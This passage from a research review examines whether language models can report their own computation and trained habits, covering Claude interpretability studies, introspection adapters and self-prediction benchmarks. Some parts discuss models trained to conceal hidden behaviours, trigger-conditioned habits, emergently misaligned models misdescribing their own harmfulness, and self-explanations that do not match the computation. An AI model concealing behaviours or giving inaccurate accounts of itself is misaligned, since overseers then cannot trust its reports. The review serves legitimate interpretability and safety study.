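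None of the four studies of internalisation tested this by changing a rule and retraining the agent, and none asked a trained agent to state the skill it had absorbed. They measured success, tokens, training time and, in Liu and colleagues' case, references to missing guidance. It is therefore unknown whether these agents, like the person who can dial Mary's number but not recite it, can use a skill without being able to state it.

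ALFWorld would be a poor place to test whether an agent can still state a skill after its skill file is deleted. Any language model can explain that you open a microwave before putting food in, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the agent learned this from the file. A fair test needs an arbitrary rule, such as that clean mugs always go in the left-hand cupboard. Researchers could train the model on this rule, delete the file and ask the agent where the mugs go. They could then tell it that the mugs now go on the right, and watch which cupboard it opens.

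## Claude's counting and addition: what a model can report of its own computation

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked the company's language model, Claude, how it had reached an answer, and compared its explanation with what they could trace inside the network. The studies of skill files did not include this kind of test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude, and one of their cases was the sum 36 + 59.

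### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths through the network. One estimates the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers. The other works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the first puts the sum between 88 and 97, say, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer can only be 95.

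When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the paths they traced include no carrying step.

Haiku can add but fails the test of report, much like a driver who describes a sensible route from a map instead of the one they take. It probably never had a description of its own method to lose. Training adjusted its weights until it produced the right digits, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but nothing made the explanation match the method. If Haiku wrote out the sum digit by digit, the schoolbook explanation might well be accurate, but Haiku would then be using a different computation.

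To find the paths, Lindsey and colleagues broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They worked out what the addition features do by recording the features' activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on the way to a particular answer. To draw it, they replaced the network's feed-forward parts with an approximation made of features and held attention fixed.

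According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, these graphs trace only part of the computation. The researchers use them to form hypotheses, which they then test by changing the network's activity and observing the effect on the output. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that there is no third. If the model did some carrying in the part the graph leaves out, the researchers could have missed it.

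Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes a model that also divides the work of addition. The model computes several remainders in parallel, a method that may also help transformers learn a counter modulo 15. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 after division by 2, and 4 after division by 5 or by 10.

### Words that the model is ready to say

The addition study explains one answer at a time, so it doesn't show in general which parts of a model's activity the model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for those parts in newer versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

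At each position in a text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for each token it could write next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what a vector in the middle of the network disposes the model to say, either immediately or later on. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the middle vector affects the final vectors. For layer l, it calculates

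Jₗ = E[∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)]

Here hₗ(t) is the vector at layer l and position t, and z(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in z(t′) changes for a small change in each number in hₗ(t). E is the average over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text.

To read a middle vector, the researchers multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual last steps:

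lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The function norm rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranked list of words or parts of words.

A pattern might lead the model to write "seven" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over a thousand texts mostly cancels out those reasons and leaves a general disposition to write "seven", which the model may never act on. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, the list included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, but Claude wrote only the sentence.

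Each token has its own direction in the space of possible vectors, and usually about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of patterns that combining a few of these directions can produce. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, so most of what the network represents is in some other form.

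### Exchanging one word for another

A word could be on the list even if the rest of the network made no use of it. To check, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another word and see whether the answer changes. They measure how much of each word's direction the vector contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and c′ holds the same amounts in the opposite order. In an invented example, a vector with 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant" would end up with 0.5 units of "spider" and 5 units of "ant".

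Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears on the J-lens list, although it is in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swap "spider" for "ant", Claude answers 6.

The same method can change what Claude reports. Claude thinks of a sport and then names it as soccer, but if the researchers replace "soccer" with "rugby" in its internal activity before it answers, it says rugby. To test whether changing other parts of the activity would work as well, they split the full pattern that Claude forms for a concept into a J-space part, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variation, and the remainder. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers stopped the change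 from spreading into the J-space.

### Writing Spanish while reporting French

If the J-space holds what Claude can report, the next thing to find out is whether Claude also needs it to use the same knowledge without reporting it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages that never named their own language, and set it several tasks that depend on the language. For a Spanish passage, they then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" inside the network:

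| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

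Across eight passages, the reports and inferences changed to match the exchange on almost every trial, while the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. Claude evidently used its knowledge that the text was Spanish in all the tasks, but only some of them relied on the reportable form of that knowledge.

The word "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens list about equally often in every task, even those where replacing it made no difference. A researcher who read only the list could easily have concluded that Claude was using the word to continue the passage.

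The change affects what Claude says and infers but not its writing. This is a little like the driver who agrees that the bridge has closed and still drives to it the next morning. However, the researchers altered Claude's activity directly rather than telling it that the passage was in French, so this doesn't test whether a model can take a correction.

They also made the exchange only at the words of the question, not in the passage, so Claude could still pick up the language from the Spanish text, including whatever the J-space held at those positions. That might explain why it continued in Spanish. But the same text was available when Claude was naming the language, and in that case its answer followed the exchange.

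### Counting characters without numbers

Some texts break every line at roughly the same width. To continue one, a model has to keep track of how long the current line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages like this with three different tasks. In each case they also exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every position in the text. In one passage the results were:

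| Task | Numbers on the J-lens list | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right width | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The first letter is F for "forty" and S for "sixty". Numbers appeared most often in this task, where Claude never writes a number but has to represent one internally to find the letter.

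The pattern was the same across 11 passages. Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the list contained almost no numbers when Claude was only breaking lines. The J-lens found line lengths when Claude needed them to answer a question, so their absence during ordinary writing can't just be due to the J-lens being unable to detect numbers.

We learn little about line-breaking from the exchange, since there were hardly any numbers to exchange. The language experiment gives stronger evidence because the word was present and changing it had no effect. The line-length experiment shows instead that a model can run a computation without the reportable form and still produce that form when asked. Claude seems to do better than the typists who couldn't say where a key was, since it can report the count and use it as a premise in another task.

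It isn't clear whether Claude reports the same count that it uses to break lines. The question may put that count into a form Claude can report, or it may start a second count. In either case, numbers would appear on the list and Claude would give the right answer. The difference matters for inspection because a second count could be right when the one that controls the line breaks was wrong.

Access also depends on how the request is worded. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told models to work out line widths silently and checked how many of the numbers at the top of the J-lens list were correct. For Opus 4.5, the largest of the models, the share ranged from 14 to 56 per cent depending on the wording. In some wordings the instruction was to count the characters, and in others it was less direct, such as to work out the column number.

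The reportable form can also change while the rest of the activity stays much the same. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" moved up the J-lens list. The instruction barely changed a separate measure, taken from activity outside the J-space, that distinguishes the two languages. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected a similar measure of tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the list.

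### A sum whose result is readable

Gurnee and colleagues also used a longer arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

In tests on Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The model also had a readable entry for "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" again gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. These results are hard to explain unless the later steps take their inputs from the J-space.

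In the first addition, by contrast, 21 appeared on the list ready-made, and replacing either 4 or 17 with another number had almost no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that this addition takes place outside the J-space. If so, Claude is in much the same position as Soar, which can use the result of a rule but can't read the conditions that produced it. This would also help explain Haiku's account of 36 + 59. The sum would be available to report, but the two paths that produced it would not, so the model would have to get its explanation from somewhere else. Applying the finding to Haiku is an inference from one model to another, since nobody reports running the J-lens on Haiku 3.5 while it explained itself.

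The failed exchanges of 4 and 17 are also weaker evidence than they look. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one item for another in questions about countries, months, animals and number words. At normal strength, the answer changed to match the exchange in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. They suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that the J-lens directions don't match. In the second case, exchanging 4 for another number would do nothing even if the model's working copy of the 4 were reportable.

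They also used the J-lens to re-examine some of the addition features from the 2025 study. One feature is active when a sum ends in 95. On its input side, the lens picked out numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and on its output side, numbers ending in 95. If the two-path account is right, this feature is where the rough size and the last digit would be combined. Because the feature comes from the earlier study, this result is a second reading of the same evidence rather than a new discovery of the paths.

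### Answers that need a middle step

The question about spiders has a hidden middle step, because Claude has to identify the animal before it can give the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues assembled 50 questions of this kind, replaced each middle step with another item from the same category, and counted how often the answer that fitted the new item became the most likely one. This happened in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

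The direction for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", so the exchange could have changed the answer directly. The researchers therefore compared exchanging the middle step with exchanging the answer. Exchanging the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses that step to work out the answer.

The researchers also captured the middle step without using the J-lens and split the result as before. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, or 6 per cent when they held the J-space part fixed. So most of this reasoning passes through the form that the model can report, though that form is only a small part of the activity. In the failed trials, Claude may have reasoned some other way, or the lens may have had the wrong direction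 for the concept.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every position, over a band of layers. They exempted any words that Claude was about to write, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from speaking. They ran 14 tasks at three strengths of removal.

Even the strongest removal made little difference to five of the tasks:

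- multiple-choice exam questions
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage
- judging the tone of a text
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero. It also got worse at trivia questions, analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation and sonnets, and did much worse on these than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with its own J-space intact. But Sonnet's ordinary writing remained fluent.

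The other two tasks used the same school word problems, once with written steps and once without. The removal did much less damage when Claude wrote out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the text holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

They describe the tasks the model could still do well as shallow or automatic. Those tasks also give the model the options or text it needs, so it only has to choose or find something, whereas the tasks whose scores fell require it to come up with an answer. Trivia doesn't fit easily into the distinction between automatic and deliberate work, because its score fell even though Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Perhaps many trivia questions need more than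 simple recall, or perhaps recognising a fact is easier for a damaged network than producing one.

### Automatic is not the same as practised

Anthropic explains Claude's fluent Spanish by comparing it to a skill practised on enormous amounts of text. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary practice. A model of this kind has presumably practised translation a lot too, yet translation was among the abilities that declined.

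Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic" in a language model. But that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. To test the claim, they would need another way to identify automatic tasks, and they acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

Their experiments mostly compare different tasks in a trained model, but some make comparisons across training. One compares a model trained only to predict text with the version trained further as an assistant. Another examines several training stages of a model that learned to cheat at coding tasks, and a third compares Haiku before and after training on written ethical reflections. None follows a single skill as it improves with practice. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know when in training the J-space first appears.

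There is no evidence that Claude once counted characters in readable numbers and stopped as it got better. The count may have been in its present form from the start. Of the five causes of lost access, the experiments support one, that the procedure is in a form the reasoner can't read, although a question can bring out a readable version. They don't show that practice produced that form. The researchers worry that enough training could turn a harmful behaviour into a fixed circuit that the J-lens would miss, but they haven't tested this.

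### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, but it has other faults, such as sometimes showing the final answer too early and missing the steps before it.

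The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought about spiders or to a different one. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens also finds almost nothing readable in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers can't tell whether those layers contain nothing that Claude could report or something reportable that the lens misses.

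These gaps affect what anyone can conclude from a missing word. In the line-length experiment, asking a question made the missing numbers appear. If a concept never appeared, whatever the question, its absence would be much harder to interpret.

### A shared workspace, and who has checked it

Gurnee and colleagues based their experiments on global workspace theory, which tries to explain why people can report some of what their brains are doing but not the rest. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and people can report a piece of information once it enters a small shared store that the other processes can read. Soar's working memory has a similar role.

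Like such a store, the J-space is small and has unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. But the brain's version depends on signals that loop back to earlier stages, which a single pass through a transformer does not have. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and its ability to report a line length does not depend on that question.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory as an account of the brain (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, in May and June 2026. The research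 report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their queries. The work therefore received some expert criticism before it was published, but such commentary does not replace having another group repeat the experiments.

The main results come from Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't access the internal activity needed to repeat the experiments. Anthropic has released its code and prompts, so others can try the method on models with public weights, as a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia does. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is a useful check that the lens works outside Anthropic, but it doesn't repeat the language and line-length experiments, which are based on eight and eleven passages respectively.

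## Models asked to describe behaviour they were trained into

A model that learns a habit purely from examples was never given a description of it, so it has none to lose. It is like a driver who learned a route by following a colleague's car and has to work out the list of turnings afterwards. Yet some language models can correctly describe such habits when asked, without looking back at the examples or at their own behaviour.

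### Risky choices with no mention of risk

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one. One group of models learned always to take the risk, and another always to play safe. The examples covered many scenarios and never labelled either option as risky, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices tended to call themselves risk-seeking, and the others tended to call themselves cautious.

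The models couldn't have copied these descriptions from the training examples, which contained none. They couldn't have inferred them from earlier choices in the conversation, because there were none. A general habit of claiming to be bold, or careful, would have led both groups to give the same answer.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the tasks on other models. They asked one model whether it preferred risk or safety. They also told it that it had been fine-tuned to treat lotteries in a particular way and asked it to guess which way. After ordinary fine-tuning, all the answers about risk matched the training. For a model trained to write insecure code, 82 per cent of answers did. The third task was a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word without saying it first.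 When asked about the word, the model gave a suitable answer 72 per cent of the time for "ring" and 68 per cent for "spring".

The perfect score on risk is weak evidence, because the question has only two possible answers. The word game is harder to pass by luck. One of its questions, for example, asks for a film title that contains the word.

A conditional habit was harder to report. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when its input contained a certain trigger. The model learned to do this almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at answering whether it had such a trigger.

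### What Macbeth wants in a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for something more detailed than an attitude to risk. They invented 100 decision-makers with names such as Macbeth and Thor and gave each a different kind of choice, such as between flats or between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random preference weight between −100 and +100 (nothing to do with the weights of the network). The decision-maker takes the option with the higher total

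ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where each ω is a preference weight and each o is the option's rescaled value on that attribute. As an invented example with two attributes, suppose Macbeth's preference weights are −40 for floor area and +70 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores −36 + 14 = −22, and one with 0.3 and 0.6 scores −12 + 42 = 30, so Macbeth takes the second.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the preference weights in the examples. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the preference weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those preference weights.

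In a second round of fine-tuning, the researchers showed the models the correct preference weights for half the decision-makers, then tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the weights a model stated and the weights that governed the choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Whose statements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, about the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
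| The fine-tuned model, about its own choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the control. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the original models couldn't infer his preferences from common sense, and their guesses were close to worthless. The fine-tuned models must have learned his preferences from the choices they trained on.

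Training in self-report also improved reports of preferences that nobody had implanted. When the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can again help a model report accurately. The assumption that Jean Valjean wants cheap cereal could guide both the model's choice and its stated preference for low prices, without the model having any access to how it chooses.

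### An adapter that makes models describe themselves

Few models describe their training well without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make every copy state its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also works on copies that were not used to train it.

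Researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess them. With the adapter attached, 50 of the models described their behaviour correctly at least once. This standard is lenient, because a model could meet it while also making many false claims. In a stricter test, an automated investigator could submit ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the adapter, against 53 per cent with the next best tool.

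In a separate test on Qwen3 models of three sizes, fewer than 10 per cent of each model's descriptions were correct without the adapter. With it, the smallest model described its behaviour correctly 38 per cent of the time and the largest 77 per cent.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to unintended side effects, such as a greater tendency to help with harmful requests. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how each had changed from its original. Adapters trained on these measurements could also describe changes in models and categories of harm that were not in their training data. The adapters generally performed better when they received the effect of the fine-tuning separately from the original network's activity.

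These results show that a model's weights contain information about its behaviour that the model can learn to report with a little further training. But researchers supplied the link between that information and the model's reports. Similarly, if Soar's programmers added a module that printed its rules, we would learn a lot about the rules but little about what Soar could read before.

### Reading a state, or one change with two effects

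There are two main explanations for the unaided reports. A model trained to take risks may represent its own tendency internally and use that representation when asked about itself. Or the training may make a single change that affects both choices and self-descriptions. The change that makes the model more likely to choose the risky lottery would then also make it more likely to use the word "risk" when describing itself, without any part of the network having to examine another.

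Wang and colleagues found evidence of a simple shared change. They fine-tuned a model by training an adapter at a single layer, then recorded what it added to the network's activity. The additions lay along almost the same line whether the text was about a risky choice or the Battle of Trafalgar, so the adapter was in effect adding one fixed vector. For the model trained to play safe, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and terms for reduction in several languages. They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them in many of its processes, and that fine-tuning just pushes the model towards one of these concepts.

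Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would do. An adapter of the usual kind alters a layer so that it computes

h = (W + (α/r)·BA)x

where x is the layer's input, W its original weights, α a scaling factor, and A and B two small matrices whose size depends on r, the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. The adapter can then only add the vector B to the layer's output, in an amount that depends on x. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed the adapter and added one vector directly, leaving the original weights as they were. The table shows how often the models' self-descriptions matched their training.

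| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| One vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vector in the last row came from training only on examples of the behaviour, so the model described the behaviour without being trained to do so. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and swapping them produced the right description only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. This suggests that the vectors do not work by switching on a general ability to introspect, since each should then have helped with the other task.

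This makes the second explanation more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the first. The model might already be able to detect features of its own state, and the added vector would then give it something to detect. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding vectors for particular concepts to Claude's activity and asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

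Lindsey counts a model's report as introspection only if it is correct, depends on the state it describes, and was not worked out by reading the model's own output. The model must also have represented the state as its own before putting it into words. He imagines stimulating a model towards the word "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model might reply "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely word to finish the sentence. The same objection applies to asking a model whether it prefers risk or safety.

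### When behaviour and self-description separate

A single change to a model does not always move its behaviour and self-description together. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) easily moved one without the other by adding various vectors to four models. They measured how the models gambled in a card game and a balloon-pumping game, and how the models answered personality and risk questionnaires.

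Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and the gambling in none. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a game changed the gambling in all 16 comparisons and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. The two sets were nearly perpendicular. Combining one vector of each kind with opposite signs usually made a model report more caution while taking more risks, or the reverse.

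Kocielnik and colleagues reconcile this with Betley and colleagues' result by suggesting that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single vector produced the self-descriptions in a model whose weights were unchanged. The kind of vector may matter more. Vectors built from one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, so they hardly captured a general tendency to take risks. Betley and colleagues' examples covered many scenarios, and a vector that works for all of them probably has to represent something broader. Nobody has compared the two kinds of vector directly.

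Fine-tuned models can also misdescribe themselves. Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then trained the models on correct material to reverse it (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with judges' ratings of their worst answers.

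The reversal changed the models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on false trivia scored 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62. After retraining, they rated themselves 0.14 but still scored 0.43, mostly because of the two smaller models.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes six versions of one model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful material. All six became harmful. When they had to choose which of two AI systems they resembled, the versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the harmful one at least 96 per cent of the time, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the well-behaved one every time.

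Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate reports may involve no inner access. Training on harmful advice may teach a model to play a malicious character, which would include describing itself as malicious. This is a version of the shared-change explanation, but it doesn't explain why the other three versions act maliciously without describing themselves that way. The insecure-code result also seems to conflict with that of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose similar model usually described its code as insecure. But a model could describe its code accurately and still misdescribe its character, so the two results may be compatible.

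### Scoring self-knowledge as prediction

All these experiments start by giving a model an unusual tendency. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models know their ordinary behaviour. They used 12 models and nine behavioural tests, each divided into conditions. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and its conditions are academic subjects. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. To score well, it has to know in which subjects it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

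| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, shown its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
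| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35 against 0.24. This comparison is slightly unfair, because averaging cancels some of the models' individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, which avoids this problem. The answers correlated only slightly better with the model's own behaviour (0.27) than with the others' (0.25).

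The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was on harmful behaviours, for which models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger, more recent models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the behaviour that is specific to one model as

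1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. This comes to about 0.04 for a test of which subjects a model finds hard, where general knowledge is nearly all there is. But it reaches about 0.97 for some tests in which agents have to follow a company's policies, and self-prediction was poor there too. (In those tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction, which made prediction harder.)

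The models did show a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models to predict one of their own biases. They measured how much more readily each one endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no", which varies from model to model. They then fine-tuned each model on its own results and tested its predictions on new categories of question. The correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek.

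However, the fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour. Llama's changed most, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before. The improvement also carried over to only some other behaviours. On a test of demographic bias in decisions, all four models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better, even after allowing for this change. But Blandfort and Pawar found no consistent gain in predicting which subjects a model does badly in or when it gives in to users.

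Another kind of training taught models to predict a detail of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 46 to 74 per cent, while its score for describing its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain the difference. When the network has to predict its next response, it computes that response in the same pass, so training only needs to link the prediction to something already there. A rate across many situations is in the weights "only procedurally", and no single pass represents it, just as a driver can't learn from one drive how often they brake for amber lights. Training can therefore only add a separate fact, such as that the model answers yes to 83 out of 100 questions of a certain kind. If so, the model has a habit and a separate statement about it, and further training can change the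 habit without updating the statement.

### How far the findings agree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies asked. Betley and colleagues asked about one tendency that training had pushed to an extreme, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how a behaviour varies between conditions. A model could pass the first kind of test by correctly reporting that it gives in to users far more than most models do, yet score zero on the second because it cannot report whether it does so more in law or in chemistry. A strong implanted tendency also makes a model unlike other AI systems, so a generic answer would be wrong, whereas a generic answer about ordinary behaviour is often nearly right.

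The statement "I prefer risk" describes a model's disposition, not the method the network uses to choose. Even Plunkett and colleagues' preference weights summarise many choices, and the network may never calculate a weighted total. So a model can state its preference weights fairly well and still be wrong about the steps it takes, as Claude was when it explained how it did addition.

These distinctions don't remove every conflict. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported hundreds of arbitrary preference weights. These are too detailed to count as one broad tendency, and the models couldn't have inferred them from a general theory of AI assistants. A shared change could still explain the reports if training tied each name to its own set of likes and dislikes, but the single-vector experiments didn't test anything that complex.

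The studies' results also differ on whether training in self-report carries over to other behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues found that it improved their models' reports of preferences the models already had, while Blandfort and Pawar found no broad transfer. The difference may arise because Plunkett and colleagues stayed within one kind of task. Or their models may have become better at stating what anyone would expect a character such as Jean Valjean to want. Researchers could test this by having a different model state those preference weights and checking whether it does just as well.

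## Correcting a fact held in a model's weights

The models in those experiments had learned tendencies, which show in their behavior. A model's weights hold a fact such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother only as numbers, even though it seems like simpler knowledge because the model can state it in a sentence. Holding the fact this way limits which questions bring it out and how anyone can correct it.

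### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Thirty facts always put the name first, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Another thirty put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

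| Order in training | Correct when the question follows that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model had learned a fact with the name first and was then asked for the name, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, other training settings and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these changes helped. A model could easily reverse the fact when the sentence was in its prompt, so the failure wasn't caused by misunderstanding the logic.

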